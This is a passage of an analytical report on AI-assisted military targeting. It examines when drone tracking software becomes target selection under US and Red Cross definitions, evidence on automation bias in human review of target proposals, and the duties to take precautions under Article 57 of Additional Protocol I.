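Some developers want to make this interval much longer. In a test in western Ukraine that the Kyiv Independent attended, a reconnaissance drone photographed a parked car from every angle and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which flew to the car on its own. Light rain blurred the attack drone's camera, and it flew off course for about 20 minutes before correcting itself. The technique could extend the range to a hundred kilometres or more. At 100 km/h, the pictures of the target's surroundings would be at least an hour old when the drone arrived.

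A person can still intervene while the link to the drone works. A WhoWhatWhy reporter watched The Fourth Law test its drone software on an old Lada near Kyiv. The operator locked on, the drone dived by itself, and the operator took back control just before impact to save the car for the next test. Without the link, the drone would have needed its own way to recognise a reason to stop.

Software that detects people could in principle call off an attack after the drone loses its link. But if it stopped for every person near the target, it would call off many lawful attacks, since the people near a tank are often soldiers. If it stopped only for civilians, it would have to distinguish them from combatants, a problem that Bondar says nobody has solved. Hamilton also asked whether anyone can train drones to decide that civilians are too close to a legitimate target. Commanders can reduce the risk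 before launch by limiting how long a drone may fly without a link, or by not using the function where civilians are likely to appear. These limits matter because nobody can carry out the duty to call off an unlawful attack once the link has failed.

### How little is known about civilian harm

Public accounts of these drones focus on hits and jamming, and there is very little evidence of how many civilians have been killed or injured by tracking errors. The Lancet's strike on the pile of debris is a documented error, but no civilian is known to have been hurt there. The lack of evidence does not mean such harm is rare, because it is hard to detect. The drone usually destroys itself along with any record on board, the pilot's video may stop before the impact, and the site is often in territory that the attacker cannot visit.

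Total counts of civilians killed by drones do not help much in measuring how often tracking software fails, because they include strikes in which the pilot steered by hand and missed, and strikes in which the pilot meant to hit a civilian. Moroziuk (2026), in *Very difficult to defeat*, describes footage of small drones that stalk anything moving along the front line, including civilians on their way to work. If a pilot marks a civilian car on purpose and the software follows it until impact, the tracking has worked. An investigator who has only the wreck could hardly tell this strike from one in which the software switched from a military truck to the car.

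Armies and manufacturers could learn more from their own records if, for each strike, those records showed what the operator marked, whether the software lost it, what it re-acquired and what the drone hit. Where the link failed, a second drone filming the strike could capture what was hit. Trials on a range with ordinary traffic would at least measure how often a tracker switches from a correctly marked vehicle to another, without putting anyone at risk.

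## Where following a target becomes selecting one

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on who selects the target. A drone is hard to classify if it loses the armoured vehicle its operator marked, then follows and hits a bus. The operator selected a target, but the software picked the bus, and official definitions differ on whether that counts as selecting.

### What counts as selecting a target

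The most detailed definitions are in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines target selection as the "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". An autonomous weapon can select and then attack targets without further intervention by an operator. It counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it.

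A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Its software may look for potential targets, point them out to the operator, track them, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target, as long as the operator controls the decision about which target or group to attack. The group must be a particular one, such as the four tanks crossing a bridge. An operator who orders an attack on any T-72 has named only a type of tank and has not selected a target.

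The two definitions overlap because one depends on what a weapon can do and the other on how people intend to use it. A drone could fit both if its software can pick a new vehicle but its users want it to follow only the marked one. In practice, the intended use determines whether the drone needs senior approval. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary of defence waives this for urgent military need. Weapons intended only for semi-autonomous use are exempt, and the department's acquisition rules require officials to document that intention.

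The International Committee of the Red Cross pays more attention to what the user knows. Its May 2021 position defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, after its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile. The user does not choose the specific target, and may not know what it is or exactly when and where the weapon will strike. The organisation's 2016 working definition listed searching, detecting, identifying and tracking as parts of selecting, so under that definition a drone's tracker does some of the selecting even when it works perfectly.

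Blanchard and Bruun define autonomous weapons much as the Red Cross does now. They add that people choose a type of target in advance, and the weapon selects a particular object of that type during the attack. A weapon can do this without AI, so some people class landmines as autonomous weapons, though the US directive excludes mines from its scope.

All these definitions give the same answer in the simple cases. A drone that stays on the vehicle its operator marked is not an autonomous weapon, and a drone given only a type of target to look for is one. The definitions are less clear about a drone that loses the marked vehicle and has to find it again.

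### The overdue revision of the US directive

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2023 edition kept its central requirement, that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Scharre (2023), of the Washington think tank CNAS, thought changing this phrase would have been very significant, because the United States had built its position in the UN talks on it. He also noticed that the new edition softened the testing requirement. Tests had to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected under the previous text (Department of Defense, 2017), but since 2023 they only have to "provide sufficient confidence" of this.

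CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early November, though it may have finished one without announcing it. The 2023 definitions are therefore the latest public ones.

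In June, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the update would prevent friendly fire by both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and whether 90 days was enough to analyse the risks. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the review process into law and require weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The House draft leaves more to the Pentagon.

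### Missiles that lock on after launch

Some missiles leave the launcher before they have detected their target. The crew fires towards where it expects the target to be, and the seeker, a sensor in the missile's nose, switches on during the flight. The missile then homes in on what the seeker finds. The area in which the seeker can find something is called its acquisition basket.

This missile identifies its own target under a strict reading of the US definition of target selection. The directive nevertheless counts it as semi-autonomous on two conditions. An operator must already have selected an individual target or a specific group, and the crew must use tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that no other target is in the basket when the seeker switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on how the crew uses the missile. The missile is semi-autonomous if the crew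 fires it at a ship they have been watching on an empty sea. If they fire it into a busy strait in the hope of finding a warship, nobody has selected a target and the missile works as an autonomous weapon.

The directive does not state how likely it must be that the basket holds only the selected target. A rough calculation shows how quickly that likelihood can fall. Suppose that a vehicle can drive in any direction from the place where someone last saw it, and that similar vehicles are spread evenly over the area. The number of similar vehicles in the area that the seeker has to cover is then about:

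similar vehicles = vehicles per square kilometre × π × (speed × time)²

The figures below are invented and assume a speed of 50 km/h.

| Time since last sighting | Distance the vehicle could travel | Area to search | Similar vehicles at 1 per sq km | Similar vehicles at 50 per sq km |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 seconds | 28 m | 0.002 sq km | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| 10 seconds | 139 m | 0.06 sq km | 0.06 | 3 |
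| 60 seconds | 833 m | 2.2 sq km | 2 | 109 |

The area where the target could be grows with the square of the delay, so doubling the delay quadruples the number of vehicles the seeker could confuse with the target. Vehicles mostly keep to roads, which shrinks the area but also concentrates similar vehicles inside it. A crew can reduce the risk of confusion by firing from closer, by switching the seeker on later with an updated target position, or by waiting until the target is alone.

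The condition mentions only other targets in the basket, although civilian vehicles may be there too. Before an autonomous weapon is developed, senior officials must check that its design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review, but they still need testing and a legal review, and their crews must follow the law of war.

### Three questions about a particular attack

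The definitions and the missile example suggest three questions for telling whether software is following a target or selecting one:

- **Who fixed which object is to be hit?** A human fixes it by marking a vehicle on a screen or giving the position of a building. "Any tank in this valley" leaves the object open.
- **May the software change the object?** This depends on the program and its settings, including what it does after it loses the target.
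- **Does the human order cover the change?** An order to attack one vehicle doesn't cover another vehicle. An order to attack a particular column covers any vehicle in it.

Software is only following a target if a human chose the target and the software can't change it. Software that chooses or changes the target is selecting, even if it has permission to do so. The strike order determines whether the change was authorised or an error. When the target is a particular column, the human selects the group and the software picks within it. The US directive accepts this as semi-autonomous.

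### Re-acquisition after a lost lock

In the drone example, the operator marked one vehicle, and the order covered only that vehicle. The drone's software isn't permitted to choose another, but it can only check whether something looks enough like the marked vehicle. If the best match is a different vehicle, the software switches targets without detecting the switch.

How much this matters depends on the length of the gap and the surroundings. The table shows almost no similar vehicles within reach after two seconds in quiet country, so the best match is nearly always the marked vehicle, and it is reasonable to call this following. After a minute in the busy district, the software would be picking one of about 110 vehicles, and the operator's mark would specify little more than a type of vehicle.

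Under the US directive, a drone that picks up the bus when it resumes tracking would probably still count as a semi-autonomous weapon, because people intended it to attack only the marked vehicle. The attack on the bus would be an "unintended engagement", the department's term for force used against something commanders or operators did not mean to attack. A more useful rule in the directive requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an attack within a time and area that match the intentions of the commander and operator, and otherwise to end it or request further input from the operator. A drone with no working link can't request input, so it would have to end the attack.

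This effectively limits re-acquisition without specifying a number of seconds or metres. The directive doesn't bind Ukraine or Russia, but their developers could build in a limit, since the software can measure how long ago it lost the target and estimate how far the target could have gone.

An operator can also authorise a substitute target. An order such as "If you lose this tank, take another from the same column" limits the software to a particular group. But "If you lose this tank, take any other tank" lets the software select from a type of target, which makes the drone an autonomous weapon for the rest of its flight.

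### A weapon sent to find any vehicle of a type

Suppose a crew sends a drone to circle over a valley for 30 minutes and attack any rocket launcher it recognises. The crew has set the type of target, the area and the time, but the software chooses which launcher to attack, and the crew's order already authorises that choice. This is an autonomous weapon by all current definitions, and the US directive explicitly states that a type of target is not a specific group.

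The order can be lawful and sensible, for example in a desert valley that holds only military vehicles. But the crew has approved a rule, so the crew has to judge in advance what the drone might attack under it. A farm machine that resembles a launcher could meet the rule's conditions, and nobody would have looked at it before the strike.

In a harder variant, the crew saw one launcher enter the valley ten minutes earlier and sends the drone to find it. The crew has selected an individual target, as with a missile that locks on after launch. The drone counts as semi-autonomous only if the crew has good reason to believe that nothing else in the valley would match. If a second launcher has arrived since, the software will choose between them.

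Accounts of the Hornet, a Ukrainian mid-range drone, conflict on whether it follows a target or selects one. It follows a target if a person has marked that target, and selects one if a crew sends the drone to an area to find its own.

### Patriot in manual and automatic mode

The Patriot is a US air-defence system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to intercept them. Blanchard and Bruun describe two modes. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target, and a human operator decides whether to attack it. In "auto-fire" mode, the system attacks the selected target by itself.

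In both modes, the computer determines which radar tracks count as threats. In manual mode, it in effect proposes a target, which the operator has seconds to assess. In automatic mode, nobody has to approve each track, though an operator can intervene. The US directive calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. It exempts such weapons from senior review when they provide local defense of a base or a crewed vehicle or ship against objects such as missiles, in attacks that leave little time to react. The directive doesn't name Patriot, but a Patriot battery in automatic mode seems to fit this exemption.

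During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March the system classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew decided to fire, and both airmen died. On 2 April another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. According to published accounts, the second system was in automatic mode and launched when its crew made the launchers ready, without a separate order to fire.

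In the Tornado case a human selected the target, relying on the computer's classification. In the F/A-18 case the system selected it, and the crew may not have understood that making the launchers ready amounted to permission to fire. Both cases began with much the same error, in which software classified a friendly aircraft as an incoming missile. They show that giving the choice to a human doesn't remove an error that the human has little time or information to detect, though two incidents can't show which mode is more dangerous.

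### "Where's Daddy?"

The reported Israeli system "Where's Daddy?" alerts operators when a listed person arrives at a place such as his home. People put him on the list, possibly with help from Lavender, and the software does not choose someone else in his place. Blanchard and Bruun treat it as decision support because operators decide how to respond to the alert.

But a bomb aimed at the man in his home hits the whole building. He was chosen as a target when he went onto the list, but the alert suggests which building to strike and when. The place and time affect who else dies, since he might be alone in a car at noon and with his children at night. The decision to list him can't settle whether the expected harm to others would be excessive, so someone has to assess the house at the time of the strike.

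Suppose an army connected such an alert to an armed drone that fired without a further order. The US directive might still class the drone as semi-autonomous, because an operator selected the individual and software is allowed to time the shot. That classification is more doubtful under the Red Cross description, because the user would not know when or where the strike would happen. This uncertainty is the greater risk for the people in the house, and asking who fixed the object would miss it if "object" meant only the man. The human order has to fix both the person and the place.

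### The vehicle at Barisha

During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha, the ground commander ordered an attack on a vehicle that Maven had detected. The commander chose the vehicle, the order covered that vehicle, and the software could not change the target. These facts indicate that a human selected the target after Maven proposed it during dynamic targeting.

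The detection still influenced the choice, because the commander could not have ordered an attack on a vehicle that nobody had noticed. Even if the survivor's account is true and the men were civilians, the attack might not count as an "unintended engagement" under the US directive, because the commander meant to attack that vehicle. The strike on the school in Minab might not count either, because US forces hit the building they aimed at. The directive also covers only weapon systems, which on an ordinary reading excludes planning software such as Maven.

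### Selection spread over many phases

Cases like these support Ekelhof's objection to the debate about autonomous weapons. Many participants in that debate want humans to control a weapon's "critical functions", especially the selection of targets, and look for those functions in the weapon itself. Ekelhof argues that selection happens over several phases of the targeting cycle, and that much of it is not directly connected to any weapon. She proposes debating "autonomous targeting" instead of autonomous weapons.

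Minab shows the strength of her argument. The missiles did not select their target, so a rule about weapons that choose their own targets would not have protected the school. It is also hard to name one person who selected the school, because many people handled the old database entry.

Ekelhof thinks automation could increase human control by giving people better information. She sees the danger in adding software without considering how it changes the work of those who decide. Her argument is weaker for the drone that switches to a bus, because that last choice would be wrong even if all the earlier phases had gone well. Selection is spread over many phases, which is a reason to examine the earlier ones as well, but the final choice of object still needs its own limits.

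CSIS proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This definition could bring Maven and the weapons it supports under one set of rules, but it could also cover so much of a headquarters' software that reviewers would struggle to identify which part needs control.

### Dividing functions instead of products

Blanchard and Bruun doubt a fixed line for a different reason. They argue that what a system does depends on its settings, the rules of engagement and how commanders use it, so the same system, such as Patriot, can be decision support in one attack and an autonomous weapon in another. They suggest that policymakers look at when and how humans interact with a system, what it can physically do (including whether it is connected to a weapon), and who must authorise each step.

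This is a good argument against sorting products into two lists, but commanders and engineers can still distinguish the function of following a target from that of selecting one, even if a single product performs both. A Patriot crew can know which mode the system is in, and an order can name one vehicle or a type of vehicle.

For a drone, the order could specify the marked vehicle, how long and how far the software may search after losing it, whether it may switch to another target, and what the drone must do if it finds nothing. Engineers could then separate "find this vehicle again" from "find another vehicle of this type" and lock the second function unless a commander has authorised it. Without that separation, a software update could turn the first function into the second without changing how the drone looks.

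The US directive already works partly this way. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes generally needs the senior review, and so does an existing weapon that a modification makes autonomous. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that requires this review. Operators must also be able to see which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform, a requirement directly relevant to the F/A-18 case.

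One serious difficulty is that re-acquisition changes gradually from following into selecting, so any time limit, such as three seconds, is partly arbitrary. Speed limits are partly arbitrary too, and a limit based on tests in the expected surroundings would be better than none. The other difficulty is that an inspector who examines a drone may be unable to tell which function its crew used, and a crew under fire may have strong reasons to unlock the more permissive one. The records of target selection that the Senate draft would require could help. Even if the drone's own record is lost in the strike, the control station could keep the operator's mark, the order and the settings at launch.

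## Whether human approval catches a wrong target

Many people consider software that proposes targets safer than a weapon that selects its own, because a human has to approve each proposal. They argue that a competent human will reject a false proposal before it harms anyone. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives an example in which security staff use image software whose workings nobody can inspect, and it flags an unarmed person as a threat. Someone checks the video, sees no weapon, and dismisses the alert. If the same software controls an autonomous weapon beyond the range of its radio link, nobody can halt the attack.

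Blanchard and Bruun contrast the direct harm from autonomous weapons with the indirect harm from decision support, though they call the latter indirect only "in principle". They find that safety measures for autonomous weapons mostly limit the weapon before launch or let an operator stop it afterwards. For decision support, they say, safety measures have to focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output. That depends on whether users have enough time, information from outside the software, the skill to spot an error, and the freedom to refuse.

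### Time for each target

One of the anonymous Israeli officers Abraham interviewed reported spending about 20 seconds on each person marked by Lavender, mainly to confirm that the target was male. This check might catch the mistake if a suspect's wife now carries his phone, but not if his brother does.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the early reports that operators had only seconds per target were probably incorrect. Citing a Washington Post investigation, it says the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. One officer's habit of spending 20 seconds on a target doesn't establish what the whole army did, and neither does the army's rule that analysts must check each target independently. The officer's habit is fair evidence that some reviews were very short, but not of how long the average review took.

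Long lists give staff a reason to hurry. The invented list in an earlier section had 2,780 entries. At 20 seconds each, one person could review it in about 15 hours. At half an hour each, ten people working 12-hour shifts would need almost 12 days. If proposals rise fivefold, as Manson reports for Maven's capacity, and the number of reviewers stays the same, each proposal gets a fifth of the review time.

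Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a hearing of the US Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026 that AI had shortened decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She said "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" and doubted that a person supervising several systems could notice a wrong recommendation in time.

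### Information from outside the software

Extra time does little to help a reviewer who sees only the software's output. In GZERO Media, Manson describes a US Army artillery targeter who distrusted the system at first, came to trust it, and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared. He could see little about why the software had flagged them. This is a second-hand account of one soldier, and it does not show how many of the accepted targets were wrong. A careful reviewer would also accept most proposals if most were correct. But if the soldier had no other information about the targets, his approval did almost nothing to catch the software's errors.

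In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, human review narrowly prevented US forces from boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an AI error. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted communications and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, The Maritime Executive's summary of a CNN investigation, reports that the analyst missed the error, used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it up the chain of command. Commanders believed the report, and aircraft were in the air and teams were preparing to board when officials examined it more closely, discovered that a chatbot had helped produce it, and stopped the operation.

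The officials caught the error by asking where the claim came from, after the analyst and the commanders had both let it through. The report's ordinary format had disguised the claim's origin. The officials also had time for a last check because a cargo ship is slow. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* quotes a CNN source as saying that there is "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop will prevent civilian casualties. All published accounts of the incident rest on CNN's anonymous sources. Three senators have asked inspectors general to investigate the incident, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish what happened.

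The September hearing opened with a case from Kirkuk in 2004, when the US squad leader Nick Ellison came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Wood and Rebera argue that people can notice morally important things that no rule lists in advance. Ellison could do this because he was close enough to see the man's face. A reviewer whose screen shows only a car, two men and a machine gun can't see the panic, however good their judgement.

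### How readily people defer to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. It can lead a person to follow wrong advice, such as a false target proposal (an error of commission), or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission).

Researchers have known for decades that people are poor at monitoring machines. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) traces the problem to work from 1983 and cites a 2010 paper to argue that people defer to machines more under pressure and stress. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors from over-relying on a machine when it was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. As targeting software improves, then, reviewers may become less likely to catch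 its remaining errors, though the total number of false targets can still fall.

Some of the older evidence probably exaggerates automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. These workers had no stake in tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend, and they earned more by working fast. Three studies that gave experts a task from their real work found much weaker evidence of bias, and the four studies that found none also used experts on suitable tasks. Military reviewers are experts with a serious stake in the answer, but they too may have reasons to work fast.

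Earlier research on soldiers mostly measured their opinions. Kahn and colleagues summarise surveys by Lushenko and Sparrow in which some military respondents trusted AI in theory but were cautious about how forces should use and oversee it. These surveys don't show what the same people would do if AI gave them a wrong recommendation.

Kahn and colleagues tested this in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet looked at ten pictures of aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each, and used the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the cadet then received advice and could keep or change the first answer. The advice was described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and as well tested or still in testing. Whether it was right or wrong was random. The comparison group was 702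 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed that advice to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time (20 of 516 rounds), compared with 9.0 per cent for the public (143 of 1,592). These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, a statistical model that adjusts for background and practice scores puts the rate at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

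The public had some reason to take advice, since they got only 52 per cent of the practice pictures right, little better than guessing, while cadets got 77 per cent right. The difference in how much the two groups relied on advice remained after adjustment for practice scores, but the experiment can't show whether it comes from military training, greater experience with AI or the three years between the two surveys.

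Kahn and colleagues also report undue distrust, with cadets rejecting correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. At that rate, reviewers of proposed targets would reject many good ones, but the cadet figure may be too high. The 516 trials counted for cadets are about as many as all the easier rounds in which they received AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 per cent ≈ 519). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed a correct first answer, leaving the cadet nothing to change. Since 77 per cent of answers in practice were correct, such rounds could account for most of the supposed rejections. The figures for following wrong advice do not have this problem, because they require a change of answer.

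The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 is a better example of distrust. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the US warship *Vincennes* correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. All 290 people on board died. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 made the opposite mistake by believing a wrong classification.

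The cadets' result is encouraging for human review, but their test was easier than a real review. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the AI's advice, whereas a reviewer usually sees the software's proposal first. They could also check the answer by comparing the picture with a guide to the aircraft's features. Ten seconds may be enough for that comparison, but a reviewer cannot find out in 20 seconds whether a man belongs to an armed group. The AI was also wrong about half the time, which gave attentive cadets reason to be wary of it.

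Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* relays a less favourable view from CNN's sources, who think young analysts are used to these tools and especially likely to trust them without enough questioning. Both views could be right, since an analyst who asks a chatbot about a ship's cargo may have no equivalent of the cadets' guide to check the answer against.

### Freedom to refuse

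A reviewer who spots an error also needs the authority to stop the strike. Bode distinguishes systems that wait for a human to authorise an attack from systems that attack unless a human vetoes it within a limited time. An unsure or distracted reviewer delays the strike if the system needs authorisation, but lets it happen if the system only allows a veto. She warns that even a human who must authorise each attack can be "ornamental", giving the appearance of control without affecting the decision.

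Superiors can also discourage refusal by judging staff on how many targets they generate, as one of +972 Magazine's sources described. According to Știrile ProTV, some senior US intelligence officials think AI has put pressure on analysts to produce and circulate reports faster. Kahn and colleagues add that standing procedures might require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. Reviewers who followed those procedures would then approve false targets even without automation bias.

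A reviewer who applies the rules correctly would still approve some wrong targets. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, told the September hearing that when commanders decide how much civilian harm is acceptable, the machine works within that human framework. The reviewer works within it too, and so would approve a target that meets the commanders' limit even if that limit is too high.

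The evidence on refusal is the weakest of the four. It consists of testimony and argument, and the cadet experiment did not vary the consequences of disagreeing. A low rejection rate would not show whether reviewers feel free to refuse, because they may reject few proposals when the software is good, when they are tired or when they fear the consequences.

### The invented list after review

Before review, the invented list held 1,800 true and 980 false targets, so about 35 per cent were false. Suppose that reviewers reject half of the false targets and 5 per cent of the true ones. They then approve 1,710 true and 490 false targets, so about 22 per cent of the approved targets are still false.

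In general, let T and F be the numbers of true and false targets on the list, c the share of false targets that reviewers catch, and w the share of true targets that they wrongly drop. Then:

false share after review = F × (1 − c) / (F × (1 − c) + T × (1 − w))

| Review (invented) | False targets caught | True targets dropped | False targets approved | True targets approved | False share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
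| None | 0% | 0% | 980 | 1,800 | 35% |
| Hurried | 10% | 1% | 882 | 1,782 | 33% |
| Starting case | 50% | 5% | 490 | 1,710 | 22% |
| Two independent reviewers | 75% | about 10% | 245 | about 1,625 | 13% |
| Very careful | 90% | 10% | 98 | 1,620 | 6% |

The hurried review barely changes the list, although every target on it now has a human's approval. If reviewers reject 5 per cent of the true targets, they would have to catch about 91 per cent of the false ones to bring the share of false targets on the list below 5 per cent.

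The row with two reviewers assumes that the second catches half of whatever the first missed. If both read the same outdated record, the second may catch nothing more, which would leave the false share at 22 per cent. The percentages also assume that all false targets are equally easy to spot. Reviewers would probably catch the obvious ones first, such as a water tower marked as a radar, and the false targets that remain would be the most convincing ones.

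### Calling off an attack already under way

With target tracking, the human judges first. The operator in the drone example looked at live video and chose the armoured vehicle, so the attack began with a human's own observation of the target. After the strike command, the only control left is to abort the attack, for instance by steering the drone away. For an abort, the link has to work, the operator has to notice the error, and there has to be time to act:

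chance of a successful abort = chance that the link works × chance that the operator then notices × chance that there is still time

In the earlier example of 1,000 drone strikes, the software locked onto a different object in 12 cases, and the link still worked in about 4 of them. If operators notice the error in three of those four cases and have time to act in two of those three, they prevent 2 of the 12 wrong strikes, or one in six. The real figures are unknown.

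Another difference is that a strike on a proposed target needs someone's approval, while a drone attack continues unless someone aborts it. Failing to abort is typically an error of omission, and a tracker that has switched to a similar vehicle may still report a good lock, giving the operator no reason to look again. Kahn and colleagues tested only errors of commission, so the cadets' good result does not show how well they would monitor a drone.

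An operator with a working link has one advantage over a reviewer at headquarters, which is live video that can show, for example, a family car that has just stopped beside the target. In a planned strike, staff can combine the two checks by approving the target from the folder and then having someone watch the site with authority to call off the attack. This would not help with a weapon that nobody can redirect after launch.

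Bode cites reports of Ukrainian attack drones that complete the last stage of an attack without human approval. If the operator marked the target beforehand, a human has still judged it.

### Ways to improve the check

The best-supported remedy is checking the target against a source of information that the software did not use, which could have caught the error at Minab. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs made people engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently.

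Reviewers could also record their own judgement before they see the software's, as the cadets did. This may help, but the experiment did not compare it with the reverse order. The software would also save much less labour, because someone would have to examine the evidence for each proposed target from scratch. An army might use this method only for targets in populated areas.

Displaying the software's uncertainty is easier, but it can mislead. People do respond to information about reliability. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser was well tested. This didn't benefit them in the experiment, because the "well-tested" advice was wrong as often as the rest. Displaying a confidence score could have made users of the Air Force program worse off, because the program was overconfident. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or mentally demanding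 explanations can also increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Showing where each claim came from and how old it is may be more useful than showing a score. If the report had noted that a chatbot identified the Chinese ship's cargo, the first reader might have stopped it.

Commanders could also limit the pace by capping the number of proposals per reviewer, which would follow Wood and Rebera's suggestion to treat human judgement as a finite resource. At half an hour per target, ten reviewers on 12-hour shifts could handle 240 a day, so the commander would have to decide which of the 2,780 to review first. The delay matters little for fixed targets. If a missile battery is about to fire, though, a delay could get the commander's own troops killed, so a cap would need an exception for such cases. A minimum review time achieves little if the reviewer spends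 it looking at the same screen.

None of these measures shows how many errors reviewers catch. An army could find out by adding known false targets to training lists and having reviewers work at the pace and in the conditions of a real operation. Mysyshyn asked for tests under realistic time pressure that also examine whether operators can interrupt the system. Feldstein wants the Pentagon to collect data on whether AI-assisted strikes hit their intended targets and whether errors contributed to civilian deaths. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved. The Pentagon would first have to restore some of its ability to collect such data. According to Military Times, its inspector general found in May 2026 that funding for the civilian-harm programme's data platform had ended.

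## Who answers for a wrongful strike

A reviewer who misses a false target, or an operator who cannot stop a drone that has switched to following a car, may have broken no law. The law of war requires attackers to take precautions, not to be right every time. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on wars between states, lists most of these precautions. Queguiner explains that before the treaty, these duties rested on the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and custom.

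### What Article 57 requires

Article 57 requires people who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target. Most of this work comes before the strike command, so the duty covers checking target proposals. The article also requires an attack to be called off once it "becomes apparent" that the attack is unlawful, and this duty matters most after the strike command.

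Once a drone's link has failed, nobody can call off the attack, so the legal question shifts to the choice of weapon. Article 57 also requires planners to take all feasible precautions when choosing weapons, which covers a commander's decision to send a drone down a busy road when nobody can recall it.

The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the protocol, but Russia and Ukraine are. Customary law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as binding, also applies to non-parties. The Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law includes both duties, but its duty to cancel an unlawful attack is slightly weaker than the treaty's because it requires an attacker only to do everything feasible. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions. According to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), the first precaution the manual lists is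 to review how accurate and reliable the information behind a target is.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, after weighing military and humanitarian considerations. An attacker may consider the danger to its own scouts and the other demands on its drones and analysts. If it does everything feasible and still hits a clinic, it has not broken this rule. The treaty's drafters considered an absolute duty to identify targets correctly and rejected it as unrealistic.

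States disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. In Sari's survey of military manuals, Norway asks that this be more likely than not, while France and Spain ask for "reasonable certainty". The United States asks for an honest belief based on more than speculation, and under its manual, being a man of military age is not enough by itself. In 2006, Israel's Supreme Court demanded "most thoroughly verified" information about any civilian the army accuses of taking a direct part in the fighting. Sari thinks no fixed threshold can work, because the required certainty depends on the military advantage and the harm a mistake would cause.

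These standards can lead to different conclusions about the same list. Suppose an officer knows only that software has listed a building and that 65 per cent of listed buildings are military, as in the invented list from earlier. The Norwegian test would seem to allow the strike, but 65 per cent is not reasonable certainty on any ordinary reading. The 20-second check that one Israeli officer described for Lavender's list would add little under any of these standards.

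### Verification when a machine does part of it

Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, divides verification into four steps. Someone has to gather information about the target, judge how reliable it is, decide whether the target meets the legal definition of a military objective, and confirm that the object about to be hit is the one that was assessed. He calls the last step individuation. For example, rocket launchers as a class are military objectives, but someone still has to confirm that a particular shape on a sensor is a launcher and not a lorry.

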